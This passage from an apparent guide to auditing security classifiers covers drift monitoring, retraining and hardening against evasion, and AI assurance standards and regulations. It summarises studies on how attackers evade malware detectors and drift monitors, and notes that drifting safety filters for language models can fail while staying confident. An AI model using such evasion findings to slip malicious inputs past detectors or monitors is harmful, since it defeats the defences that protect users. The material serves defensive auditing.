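The team stores a reference batch, for example the features of 5,000 files from the training period, and the monitor collects a new batch each week. A common method, maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar the files are within each batch with how similar they are across the two. To check whether the difference between the batches could be due to chance, the software mixes them, splits the mixture at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. If fewer than 5% of the splits do, it reports drift. At that setting, a weekly test will raise two or three false warnings a year on average, even if nothing changes.

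*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two others on 20 combinations of malware families. One of the others learns a boundary around most of the older data and tracks how many new files fall outside it. The study compared models that were never retrained, retrained at every interval, or retrained only when a monitor reported drift. Models retrained only after reported drift were far more accurate than those never retrained. They were only slightly less accurate than those retrained at every interval and needed fewer retrainings.

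This is good evidence that such monitors can save work, but they miss any change that leaves the inputs looking the same, so a team that relies on them alone will not retrain when one occurs. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this kind of change as both harder to observe and more damaging. For example, criminals might start to break into companies with a remote-support program that many IT departments use. The file is identical, but its arrival on an accountant's laptop may now indicate a break-in.

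Drift monitors can also miss changes in rare attacks. If 100 of a million daily emails are attacks and all 100 change overnight, 99.99% of the inputs stay the same. The monitor will probably miss that change but report drift when a popular newsletter changes its layout. Setting a maximum age for the model, such as three months, limits the damage when the monitor misses a change.

### Monitors that watch the model's confidence

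Another kind of monitor records the distribution of the detector's scores in a normal period, including how many fall close to the threshold, and raises an alert if the distribution changes. A growing number of scores around 0.5 suggests that the model is receiving files it cannot classify confidently. This monitoring takes almost no extra work if the organisation already logs scores. Some versions assess each input separately and send the most unusual ones to an analyst.

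Monitors that track a classifier's confidence miss confident mistakes. If a new kind of malware gets a score of 0.02, the monitor can't distinguish it from a harmless file. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), which covers filters that guard language models, cites evidence that a small drift in a filter's internal representation of text can make its accuracy collapse while its confidence stays high. Steady confidence is therefore weak evidence that a detector still works.

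### Testing on freshly labelled samples

The most direct way to monitor performance is to repeat the test. Each month the team draws a random sample of recent inputs, has people or another independent source label them, and compares the detection and false alarm rates with the pass mark. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that methods based on performance are considered more reliable than methods that compare inputs, but that the labels they need are generally lacking for malware.

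*DRMD* cites estimates that Google's app store receives up to 10,000 apps a day and that an average company can manually review about 80. A team that used all of that capacity for a monthly test would label 1,600 apps in 20 working days. If 10% were malicious, the sample would contain 160 threats. That is enough to notice a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80% in most months, but a fall to 85% would usually look like chance variation. If only one input in 10,000 were a threat, the sample would probably contain none, and the team would have to add threats from other sources.

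Many teams label the samples that the model is least sure about, because training on those improves it most. This is a sensible way to choose training data, but the error rate on such samples is a poor estimate of the error rate on ordinary traffic. To measure the latter, the team needs a separate random sample of traffic.

Label delay slows this kind of monitor further. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable, so a test that uses last month's verdicts may count undetected malware as harmless. Even a shorter delay can let many attacks through. If a system receives 100 attacks a day and its detection rate falls from 95% to 75%, it misses 20 more a day. If labels take 90 days to settle, it will have missed about 1,800 more by the time the first day's result is reliable.

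A reasonable arrangement is to use the two quicker monitors to decide when to label extra samples, and the labelled samples to decide whether performance has fallen. The auditor can test this arrangement by replaying a past failure. In the invented phishing filter case, the auditor would run the May and June mail through the monitors and check whether any of them reacted to the QR codes, and on what day.

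### What retraining does to robustness

Teams usually respond to drift by retraining, but this can undo protection against evasion. *REPLICANT* (McFadden et al.) compared five ways of maintaining the same Android detectors over three years. Each monthly update used 400 newly labelled apps. A "hardened" detector was also trained on malware altered to evade it. One test attacker had full access to the original detector, while the other saw only its verdicts.

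| Maintenance | F1 over time (AUT) | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened once | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates that include new altered malware | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that adapting to drift and resisting attacks are "largely orthogonal", meaning that progress on one brings little progress on the other. Monthly updates nearly doubled the F1 score but barely hindered the attackers, while hardening hindered the attackers but barely improved the F1 score. The fourth row matters most to an auditor because it shows that a vendor could harden a detector, pass an evasion test, follow a normal update schedule, and still end up with a model that one in five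 attacks gets past. Only the updates that included newly altered malware kept both benefits.

The very low success rates should be read with some caution because these attackers did not adapt to the updates. In a separate experiment, new attackers with full access learned to beat the hardened detectors about 10% of the time. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when they could make only the changes the defenders had trained against, but 91.3% of the time when the researchers doubled the set of changes. Defenders therefore need to keep updating the hardening as attackers learn new methods.

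Li and colleagues studied a Windows detector designed to cope with drift. Each month it learned from a fixed set of older files and 500 recently labelled ones, and the researchers tested it on the following month's malware. Adapting to drift did not make it robust to attack, as the previous section shows, and the way to harden it depended on the attack. Against attacks on real programs, adding altered versions of the recent malware to the training data was enough. This cut attack success from 13% to about 5% and lowered the detection rate by no more than 4 points. Altering the older malware too reduced attack success only to about 3%, but it lowered the detection rate by 32–44% and lengthened each monthly update from about 45 minutes to 18.4 hours. Altering the older data was essential against the attack on the detector's image of the file.

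An auditor should therefore ask for the ordinary detection rate before and after any hardening. If the vendor in this case had reported only attack success, the worse of the two versions would have appeared to be the better one.

Attackers may also have to get past the drift monitor. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) combined a malware classifier with a monitor that sent the 500 most unusual files to analysts. An attack succeeded only if the classifier judged the file harmless and the monitor left it out of those 500. Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware generally worked better, and on Windows files the success rate rose from roughly 78% to nearly 100%. With one type of monitor added, success could fall as the changes grew, because heavily altered files looked unlike anything in the training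 data. Such files could still get past both the classifier and another type of monitor, which draws its own dividing line between harmless and malicious files and measures how far each file is from it. The results of poisoning the training data similarly depended on the monitor's design.

A monitor can thus add real protection, but the auditor has to test it together with the classifier. The test also favored the defenders, because analysts examined 8% of the Windows files (500 of about 6,200) and 12% of the Android apps. A company that can review 80 of 10,000 apps examines only 0.8%, so an attacker's file is much less likely to reach an analyst.

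Retraining can also make a model worse at detecting older threats, which *Navigating the Latent Manifold* lists as a separate risk from unnoticed drift. A model trained only on recent files may stop detecting malware from three years ago, which an attacker can still download and use. Each retest should therefore include old threats as well as new ones.

### Evidence to request

For a drift review, the auditor should ask for the following records, covering at least the past year:

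- **Scores by month.** These should include the numbers of threats, misses, harmless inputs and false alarms, not just an F1 score, with the threshold and model version in use. The auditor can then calculate either time-based score and check whether a change is larger than chance. Each month also needs a note of how long its labels had to settle.
- **Retraining triggers.** The team should have a written rule for when to retrain, a log of the monitors' warnings, and a record of what it did about each one. If a monitor reported drift in March and the team retrained in August, someone should be able to explain the five months.
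- **Retests after each retraining.** The approval for each new version should rest on results for recent threats, older threats and recent harmless inputs. If the vendor claims that its detector resists evasion, there should also be a new attack test with the same budget as the last one.
- **Rollback records.** These show when the team went back to an earlier model, why, and for how long. A stored model keeps ageing, and it may have a weakness that the newer version had fixed. The team should test it on current threats before relying on it, and the record should contain the result.

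Months with no measurements also need an explanation, because a team busy with an incident may stop measuring just when its detector is failing.

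## General standards for AI assurance and what a certificate shows

Buyers usually get a certificate, or a sentence in a brochure that names a standard, and few see the vendor's drift records or attack tests. Some of these standards cover how an organisation manages AI, some cover how it runs its tests, and a few cover how to measure a particular model. Most of the available certificates are for the management standards.

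### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) lists the standard's areas as organisational context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and continual improvement. ISO/IEC 27001 has the same structure. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, companies in practice have to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

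An annex lists 38 controls, and the company explains in a statement of applicability which ones it uses. Several overlap with a model audit, but the company writes its own criteria for each. One requires a process for recording where data came from, another requires the company to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and by what criteria, and a third covers monitoring systems in operation.

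The first certification audit has two stages. Auditors read the documents and check that the company is ready, then return to interview staff and sample records. The company must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it gets a certificate. The certificate then follows the same three-year cycle as one for ISO/IEC 27001.

Suppose an auditor samples one release of a phishing filter at each of two companies. The first company's procedure requires a detection rate of at least 60%, and the test report gives 63%, so the release conforms. The second company's procedure requires 95%, but the report gives 93%, and a manager released the filter without recording a reason. The auditor reports a failure at the second company, although its filter may be much better.

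An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a buyer no information about a given model's error rates. CEPA similarly notes that OpenAI's certificate does not guarantee accurate answers from ChatGPT. In the invented example, the company could have kept a valid certificate throughout June, when its phishing filter caught 47% of attacks. A good auditor might have asked how the company would learn of attacks missing from its test set, and a poor answer could have led to a finding about monitoring. That finding would not have included the 47% figure, because nobody would have measured it.

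The certificate's scope needs checking, as with ISO/IEC 27001. AWS, Google and Microsoft hold certificates for parts of their AI operations, according to CEPA.

### Who checks the certifiers

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and a firm can sell certificates without accreditation. *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001* refers to a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI, the British standards body, benefits from that warning because it sells accredited certificates, but buyers still have no easy way to judge an unaccredited certifier.

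Certifiers of any management system can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers their competence, consistency and impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems. Accreditation bodies can use it as criteria, which should help exclude certifiers whose auditors know management systems but not AI. However, a certifier can meet the standard without ever running a client's model, because it covers audits of management systems.

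UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, gave its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to BSI after a pilot scheme. BSI (2025) announced this on 17 November 2025, along with accreditation from the Dutch body RvA, but CEPA dates the UKAS accreditation to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. BSI was one of seven certifiers in the pilot's first group, and UKAS listed 12 more in a second. UKAS staff watched some of the certifiers' audits in the UK, the US, China and India. A buyer can check whether a certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically, since accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 does not carry over.

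### A useful foundation or false comfort

Companies that hold the certificate say the work behind it helped them. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards "gave us structure around AI-specific risk management, data security, and privacy". The work also helps model auditors, who should find an owner for each model, a record of data sources and a written release criterion at a certified company. Without these, an auditor can spend the first week finding out which model is live. TD Bank's unmonitored transactions show what can happen when nobody has the job of checking what a detector receives.

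Buyers may, however, treat the certificate as evidence about the product. CEPA calls it AI's "first global trust mark", and trust marks are most useful to people who don't plan to examine the evidence behind them. Cost makes this problem worse, because CEPA expects small vendors to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. A small company with an excellent detector may therefore lose a contract to a certified company with a poor one, or it might pay for the certificate with money it would have spent on testing.

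The objection seems stronger for detectors than for most AI products. A customer soon notices if a translation tool works badly, but may not notice missed attacks for months, so a misleading certificate can go unchallenged for longer. Customers therefore have reason to ask for test results as well. Certification can make these easier to get, since a certified vendor should be able to produce the test report for its current model and its latest monitoring results within a few days. If it can't, its management system is probably documented but mostly not followed.

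### ISO/IEC 42119 on testing

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing AI systems. Part 2, an overview specification published in November 2025, defines ground truth and validation data. It applies an older software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI. Testers who follow Part 2 must use the older series' test processes and documentation rules.

ISO/IEC's approach bases testing on risk. The team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and serious each problem is, and chooses tests for the problems that matter most. For a mail filter, the risk that new attacks get through would probably rank high and lead to tests on recent phishing. A risk such as a crash on a malformed attachment calls for ordinary software tests.

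Part 2 adds two levels of testing to the usual ones, typically after the tests of individual pieces of code and before the tests of how the pieces work together:

- **Data quality testing** examines the data used to produce the model. It includes checks on the dataset, its labels and its features, and on whether the data represent what the system will meet.
- **Model testing** examines the model itself, to see whether it performs acceptably in its intended use. It includes tests of performance and robustness, and deals with the effects of drift.

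A product with several models needs both levels for each model. ISO/IEC also calls it "essential" to repeat the initial model tests periodically once the system is live. This goes further than change control, but the repeated tests must include new attacks to catch changes such as the QR codes that the hypothetical phishing filter missed.

ISO/IEC defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data that reduces performance. The definition does not cover changes that leave those properties the same, so an auditor should add them to the audit criteria separately.

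Part 2 also covers test coverage, which is easy to mistake for performance. In equivalence partitioning, testers divide the inputs into groups that the system should treat alike and test at least one input from each. If the groups are ten file formats, ten malicious files, one per format, could give 100% coverage. A detector that caught only half the malware in one format would still have a 50% chance of passing that format's only test. Full coverage shows that the testers tried every group, but estimating the detection rate for each group takes many more files.

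Most of the rest of the series is unfinished:

- Part 3 covers verification and validation, including formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system) and simulation. ISO/IEC sent the first final draft back to the committee in October 2025. A second one reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, and the US standards store still lists ISO/IEC's document as a draft.
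- Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025, and Germany's standards body still lists ISO/IEC's text as an approved work item, an early stage.
- Part 8 will cover text-generating systems that respond to prompts. ISO/IEC describes it as an approved work item for which a working group has prepared a draft.

A vendor that advertises red teaming "to ISO/IEC 42119-7" is therefore citing an unfinished document. Some certifiers already sell testing based on the series. SGS, for example, offers tests "aligned with" it that cover data quality, robustness and adversarial attack (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026). A report from such a test may be far more useful than a management certificate if it includes the samples, the threshold and the counts.

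### Standards for measuring a model

A few standards deal with measurement. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, covers how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers, including how to calculate common rates and compare models statistically. It is the general standard closest to the core of a detector audit, but it doesn't set a pass mark, so users choose their own.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its third part, on statistical methods, was a draft open for comment in February 2026, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026). The series does not cover decision trees, which many malware detectors and fraud models use.

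Data quality standards often define a ratio without explaining how to count its numerator. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 25024 measures syntactic accuracy as a ratio but does not explain how to decide whether a value is syntactically accurate. The paper sorts the measures in this standard and in the ISO/IEC 5259 series into those that software can calculate alone and those that need outside knowledge. Measuring the share of correct labels in a malware dataset needs outside knowledge. The share is easy to calculate once the wrong labels are known, but analysts may need months to find 300 wrong labels among 10,000.

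Lewis (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, criticises ISO 25059, a quality model for AI systems, because it mixes properties of the model with properties of the whole system, many of which a model developer cannot assess from the model alone. Lewis also notes that, in practice, teams test the model's performance and ignore what the system needs from it, such as speed. Both problems apply to detectors. A model might catch 95% of malicious files in the laboratory while the product times out on a tenth of them and lets those through. For each requirement, the auditor should record whether the evidence comes from the model or the whole product.

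### Security guidance from NIST and ETSI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It is voluntary, and CEPA notes that it has no official certification. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026) breaks the framework down into 72 items. This cross-reference was checked in November 2026 and still uses version 1.0. Several items are relevant to a detector. Under the framework, organisations should document how they selected data, show that a system is valid and reliable, evaluate its security, monitor it in use, and involve assessors who did not build it. Organisations choose their own measures and limits.

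NIST publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning attacks. The March 2025 edition divides attacks on predictive models, which include most security classifiers, into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. NIST released a new draft, Hamin (2026), *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November 2026, and comments close on 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which act on their own over many steps. The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

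An auditor can use the taxonomy to check that a test plan has not left out a whole class of attack. The taxonomy doesn't supply attack budgets or pass marks. For a malware or fraud model, the 2025 edition will probably remain the more convenient one.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It lists three areas: securing AI components, using AI for cyber defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025). Security classifiers fall under the first two because they are defensive tools that also need protection.

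The comment period for the draft ended on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST reports that one theme at the January workshop was how to keep the profile stable over time. This matters to auditors because a vendor that claims to follow the profile today is referring to a preliminary draft that may change.

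NIST is also developing control overlays for AI. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, for one kind of system. The plan NIST published in August 2025 includes an overlay for predictive AI. American government auditors already use SP 800-53, so the overlays may be used in more audits than a new framework would be. They will probably cover who can change a model or its data better than they cover how often the model makes errors.

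ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for the security of AI systems, is the most specific of this group on testing. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, AI systems must undergo security testing before release, and operators are expected to test again before deployment. The tests should cover manipulation and misuse. The standard encourages but does not require independent testers, and testing is expected to continue after launch. HackerOne sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize it.

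The standard grew out of a UK government code of practice from January 2025. It also covers lineage. Developers should document their data and models and provide hashes of the model components they share. Operators should check their logs for unexpected behaviour, including signs of drift or poisoning. A detector that misses most attacks could still meet all these requirements if its maker had tested it and kept the records.

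### Limited and reasonable assurance

None of the documents above sets a maximum error rate for a detector, but a vendor can state a rate and ask an independent practitioner to report on it. ISAE 3000 is the main international standard for such engagements. A statement specific enough to check might read, "From 1 July to 30 September 2026, version 4.2 at its live threshold caught 93% of the phishing messages in a random sample of 1,000 reported by customers."

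For reasonable assurance, the practitioner would check how the vendor drew the sample, have analysts relabel part of it, run the messages through the filter again and recount the results. For limited assurance, the practitioner might only interview the team, compare the monthly figures and trace a few messages. Limited assurance costs less but might well miss mislabelled messages, because analysts would not have relabelled any of the sample.

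Neither level of assurance is a percentage. If the filter caught 930 of the 1,000 messages, the vendor's statement should include the 95% confidence interval, which is about 91% to 94.5%. Assurance concerns whether the vendor produced those figures properly. It covers only what is in the statement, and a filter that caught 93% of reported messages could catch a much lower share of all phishing.

Buyers mostly want to know how the detector will perform next year. Accountants face a similar problem with profit forecasts, which have their own standard, ISAE 3400. The practitioner reports whether anything suggests that the assumptions are unreasonable and whether the forecast follows from them, but does not give an opinion on whether the forecast will come true.

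A forecast of a detector's performance would need assumptions about the mix of attacks, the retraining schedule and how quickly attackers adapt. The last is especially hard to support with evidence because attackers try to defeat the detector, whereas a company's customers do not normally try to make its sales forecast wrong. McFadden and colleagues' Android detectors declined so quickly that a sound opinion on the first month could soon have become useless. In June 2026 NIST presented Vassilev's proof about prompt filters as support for continuously monitoring and updating defences rather than relying on a finished one.

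A practitioner can give one opinion on the classifier's detection rate in a past period and another on whether the vendor's retesting controls worked during that period. Repeating both every quarter would give buyers fairly recent evidence.

### Competence and independence

Very few people can do all of this work. A financial auditor may not notice that a test set shares files with the training set, while a malware analyst may never have written an assurance report. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, found that assurance firms struggle to hire people with the full range of skills. Research for the roadmap found that firms mostly train auditors themselves because practical courses are lacking, and that there is no clear route into the job.

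DSIT considered three ways the government could improve the quality of assurance: supporting professional certification or registration of individuals, certification of assurance processes such as bias audits, or accreditation of assurance firms. It chose to start with individuals. DSIT argued that best practice is still emerging, so certifying a process now might imply a consensus that doesn't exist and would make the process harder to update. This reasoning applies well to detector audits, because a certified attack test could be out of date within a year. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products.

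In June 2026 the UK government announced a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium's first-year tasks include a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on auditors' access to information. Members include UKAS, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, adds that techUK leads a group representing companies that build, buy and use AI. These companies know what an audit involves, but some will also be audited, so the access requirements will be a good test of the consortium's independence.

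In 2025, DSIT found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance. That changed on 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB (2026) to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. The certificate is relevant to ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For a model audit, a buyer should also ask who on the team has measured a detector's performance before and who will design the attacks.

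An auditor's independence depends partly on what else it sells. SGS, for example, offers certification, advice and testing for AI. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars a certification body from consulting on a management system that it certifies, but a buyer reading a separate test report should still ask whether the testers also helped to build or tune the model. The vendor also usually pays for the audit. A fixed fee, criteria agreed in advance and a right to publish the result would reduce the pressure on the auditor to pass the model.

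Even an independent auditor can achieve little without access. DSIT lists what assurance firms may need access to, including training data, the algorithm and its parameters, outputs, and records of monitoring and changes. Like Casper and colleagues, DSIT suggests secure environments for auditors, and it cites a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

Some AI companies have since agreed to more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of the evaluator METR would get employee-like access, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four assessors, who publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms concern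 general-purpose models, but a security vendor could offer the same, and its customers would then at least know who could cut or delay the findings.

### Standards by audit component

The table shows what each document contributes to a detector audit. A dash means that the document's main subject lies elsewhere.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Data lineage | Error rates | Attacks | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
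| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, certifiable | Process for recording sources | Company sets its own criteria | Covered through risk assessment | Process for monitoring |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Published, for certifiers | – | – | – | – |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published | Data quality tests | Model tests, without a pass mark | Robustness tests | Periodic repeat of model tests |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Draft | – | Guidance on evaluation | Formal methods and simulation | – |
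| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Early draft | – | – | Red teaming | – |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published | Measures and management of data quality | – | – | – |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Published | – | Methods of calculation | – | – |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Part 3 in draft | – | – | Robustness of neural networks | – |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, voluntary | Documentation of data selection | Organisation chooses measures | Security evaluation | Monitoring in use |
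| NIST attack taxonomy | 2025 edition final, new draft open for comment | Terms for poisoning | – | Terms for evasion and other attacks | – |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Security of AI components | – | Attacks on AI and attacks using it | – |
| NIST control overlays | In development | Security controls | – | Security controls | – |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Documentation and hashes | – | Tests before release and deployment | Log checks and continued testing |
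| ISAE 3000 | In force | Opinion if the vendor's statement covers it | Opinion on a stated past rate | Opinion on a stated past test | Opinion on past periods only |

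## Rules and test schemes for particular kinds of detector

A bank's fraud model, an antivirus program and a phone's face scanner can rest on similar machine learning, but their makers and owners have very different duties. Most of the rules cover how an organisation manages or secures its detector. Voluntary test schemes for biometrics and malware products provide most of the regular measurement of how often detectors fail.

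### US banks: SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk, known as SR 26-2. It replaces SR 11-7, the general guidance from 2011, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering, according to the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Vendors that still advertise compliance with SR 11-7 are therefore citing withdrawn guidance.

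The guidance itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A fraud classifier made of decision trees fits that definition, but two other kinds of detector fall outside the guidance:

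- Fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as "alert on every cash deposit above $10,000". Many laundering monitors consist largely of rules like this, as TD Bank's did. If a bank used statistics to set the $10,000, the rule might count as a model after all.
- Generative and agentic AI. This probably excludes a phishing filter built on a chatbot's language model. The regulators still expect the bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for it.

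How much work a model needs depends on its purpose and on how much the bank relies on it. The regulators generally regard models that help meet legal requirements as riskier, so a money-laundering classifier would rank fairly high in risk. A bank could more easily classify its phishing filter as immaterial, because the guidance defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. The bank might then only list the filter and monitor its performance.

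Validation has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness* covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and development tests. A reviewer of a fraud model might ask how the developers labelled payments that the bank had blocked, since nobody could dispute those later.
- *Outcomes analysis* compares old scores with later evidence, such as chargebacks.
- *Ongoing monitoring* checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

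These parts cover much of a model audit, including drift. But the guidance doesn't mention criminals who study a model and adapt to it, so a bank could follow all of it without testing for evasion. Outcomes analysis works much better for fraud than for money laundering, where the bank rarely learns what it missed.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence, and standing in the bank to get a model changed. This would rule out an analyst whose bonus depends on launching the model, or a consultant whose report goes unanswered. The Federal Reserve adds that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank is organised, so a bank doesn't necessarily need a separate validation department. That is sensible, but an auditor should still check who chose the test data.

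Under SR 26-2, internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, and generally does not repeat the validation. An internal auditor can therefore do this job without running the classifier. This works if the validators are competent and the auditor can recognise poor validation.

The regulators accept that a bank may never see a vendor model's code, data or method, but the same principles apply. The bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, monitor its results, and justify any adjustments the bank makes. It can do some of this with little help from the vendor. For example, it can run last year's payments through a purchased fraud model and count how many of the disputed ones the model would have flagged.

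None of this is enforceable by itself. The guidance states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", while FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. A footnote in the guidance explains the difference by noting that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that skips outcomes analysis on its laundering classifier may therefore face no criticism until the classifier misses enough laundering for the bank to break anti-money-laundering law.

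The gap for newer models may not last. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

### New York's Part 504

New York State's Part 504 is a binding rule for banks and other financial firms that the state's Department of Financial Services regulates. It covers transaction monitoring, which looks for money laundering after a payment, and filtering, which stops payments that US sanctions prohibit. The text on Justia shows that the rule applies to both manual and automated systems, so a bank that uses simple rules instead of a model must still comply.

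The state rule requires firms to test the whole monitoring system before and after launch. Where relevant, the tests must cover data mapping, transaction codes, detection logic, model validation, inputs and outputs. Firms must also document their thresholds, keep checking that these remain relevant, identify every source of relevant data, and make sure that complete data reach the system. These tests should find faults like the missing transaction codes at TD Bank, although the rule does not cover TD's American bank because it has a federal charter.

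For sanctions filters, firms must check whether the name-matching method and its threshold suit their risks. An auditor could test this by taking 1,000 names from the sanctions list, changing the spelling or word order, and counting how many the filter still catches. The rule does not require that test or set a minimum catch rate.

Under Part 504, the board or a senior officer must submit a finding by 15 April each year that the firm complies. According to Justia's *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, which sets out this requirement, the firm must also keep the supporting records for five years. A firm that has found a serious weakness must document its plans to fix it and let the regulator inspect them. These files are a good starting point for a model auditor.

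The final rule is less strict than the proposal. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains that the listed features became mandatory only "to the extent they are applicable". The proposal would also have barred firms from adjusting their systems in response to a large number of false alarms, while the final rule gives them some flexibility to do so. This change is defensible because analysts who spend less time on false alarms can investigate real cases properly, but it could also let a manager raise a threshold just to shrink the queue.

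Part 504 requires "model validation" but hardly explains it. A New York bank can reasonably meet this state rule by using the validation method explained in SR 26-2, which is nonbinding federal guidance.

### Which detectors are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires them to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions and, where appropriate, take measures against poisoning and evasion. Other articles cover training data, logs and monitoring after sale. The Act sets no minimum scores, but together these duties are close to what a model audit checks.

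Most security classifiers are not subject to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it falls under one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, or if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party assessment. The Act treats cybersecurity differently under each route.

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure, people or property, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction. The results can look odd, because the Commission's examples treat an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing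 centre as high-risk, while an intrusion detector protecting the same centre's servers would fall outside this category.

The position is less clear for regulated products such as lifts, medical devices and radio equipment. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), the draft guidelines list AI used for cybersecurity in these products as potentially in scope. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes an earlier Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity components in wireless devices as high-risk.

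Both documents predate the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An intrusion detector in an office router probably meets neither condition, but one that keeps attackers from changing the dose on an infusion pump might well meet the second.

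The Commission's guidelines are not binding either. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A vendor in this position should get legal advice on the specific product rather than rely on the general statement that cybersecurity is exempt.

Annex III, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists as high-risk the systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". It does not list banks' systems for monitoring money laundering. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* points out that life and health insurance pricing has no similar exception, so a pricing model that also helps to detect fraud is still high-risk unless the fraud detector is a genuinely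 separate system.

In biometrics, the Act distinguishes verifying a claimed identity from identifying someone remotely. The recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, including for access to a device, service or building. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page therefore classes searching a database for a burglary suspect seen on a security camera as high-risk, but not phone unlocking or bank logins.

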